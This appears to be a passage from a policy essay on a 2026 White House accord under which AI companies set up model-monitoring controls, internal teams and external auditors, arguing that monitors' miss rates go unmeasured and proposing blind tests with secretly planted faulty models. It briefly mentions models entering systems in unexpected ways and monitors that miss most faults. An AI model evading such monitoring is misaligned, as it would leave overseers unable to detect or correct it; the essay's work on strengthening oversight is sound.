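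The White House accord of September 2026 is vaguer. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of its wording. Each company is to have internal controls that monitor its models, an internal team that makes sure the controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives their reports. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements.

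Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". Such an audit could have revealed before the Hugging Face incident that OpenAI's monitoring was not running. But it might not reveal that a monitor catches only 40% of what it looks for, because that monitor may still be operating as its designers intended. The accord's published wording contains no request for error rates and no promise to publish the auditors' findings. According to the accord, the four layers will give customers and the public confidence, which is a risky promise when nobody has to measure how reliable the tools are.

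The companies have since agreed dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Date | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance |

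The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, but the minimum standards could still require testing each tool on models with known faults. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as wanting controls that monitor models' alignment and keep them from entering systems in unexpected ways, but neither aim specifies how well the controls must work.

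Desai, an auditor, points out that the accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Desai wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships before they start, and reports to set out their scope, limits and main findings. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor, argues that rules would also protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Both writers would benefit commercially from stricter rules, but the worry about undercutting is reasonable, because a company has little reason to pay for a thorough audit if outsiders can't tell it from a superficial one.

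### How a requirement turns into a formality

Rules that require explanations of AI models can turn disclosure into a formality. *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) argues that US and EU policy treats explainability as central to compliance, although even the best methods often produce wrong, misleading or incomplete explanations. Explainability has several meanings, and none of the many methods is clearly better than the rest. A company can therefore meet the requirement by choosing a method that makes its model look sensible and attaching the output. The paper warns that legal thresholds may then replace scientific standards and give only a false sense of security.

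In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, a paper on military AI, Khlaaf and Myers West similarly argue that AI companies have borrowed terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" from older engineering fields and loosened their meaning. This lets the companies appear to meet established safety standards while offering only a "veneer of safety". When engineers call a system safe, they mean that its risk is below an agreed limit. For nuclear power, the risk analyst Chauncey Starr proposed an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people. AI has no such agreed limit. In Starr's view, the technologist's job in a democracy ends with measuring the risk, and elected institutions decide how much to accept. AI companies that publish only their conclusion that a model is safe enough are both measuring the risk and deciding how much is acceptable.

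Publishing a miss rate would return part of that decision to others, but a requirement to publish one could also become a formality. A developer could plant crude faults, catch 19 out of 20 and advertise a sensitivity of 95%. It could also tune its test to catch the particular faults it had planted. To prevent this, somebody else should choose the faults, keep them secret until the developer has finalized its test, and replace them after each trial. The external auditors that the six companies have agreed to hire could do this if their contracts let them build the faulty models and publish how many the tests missed.
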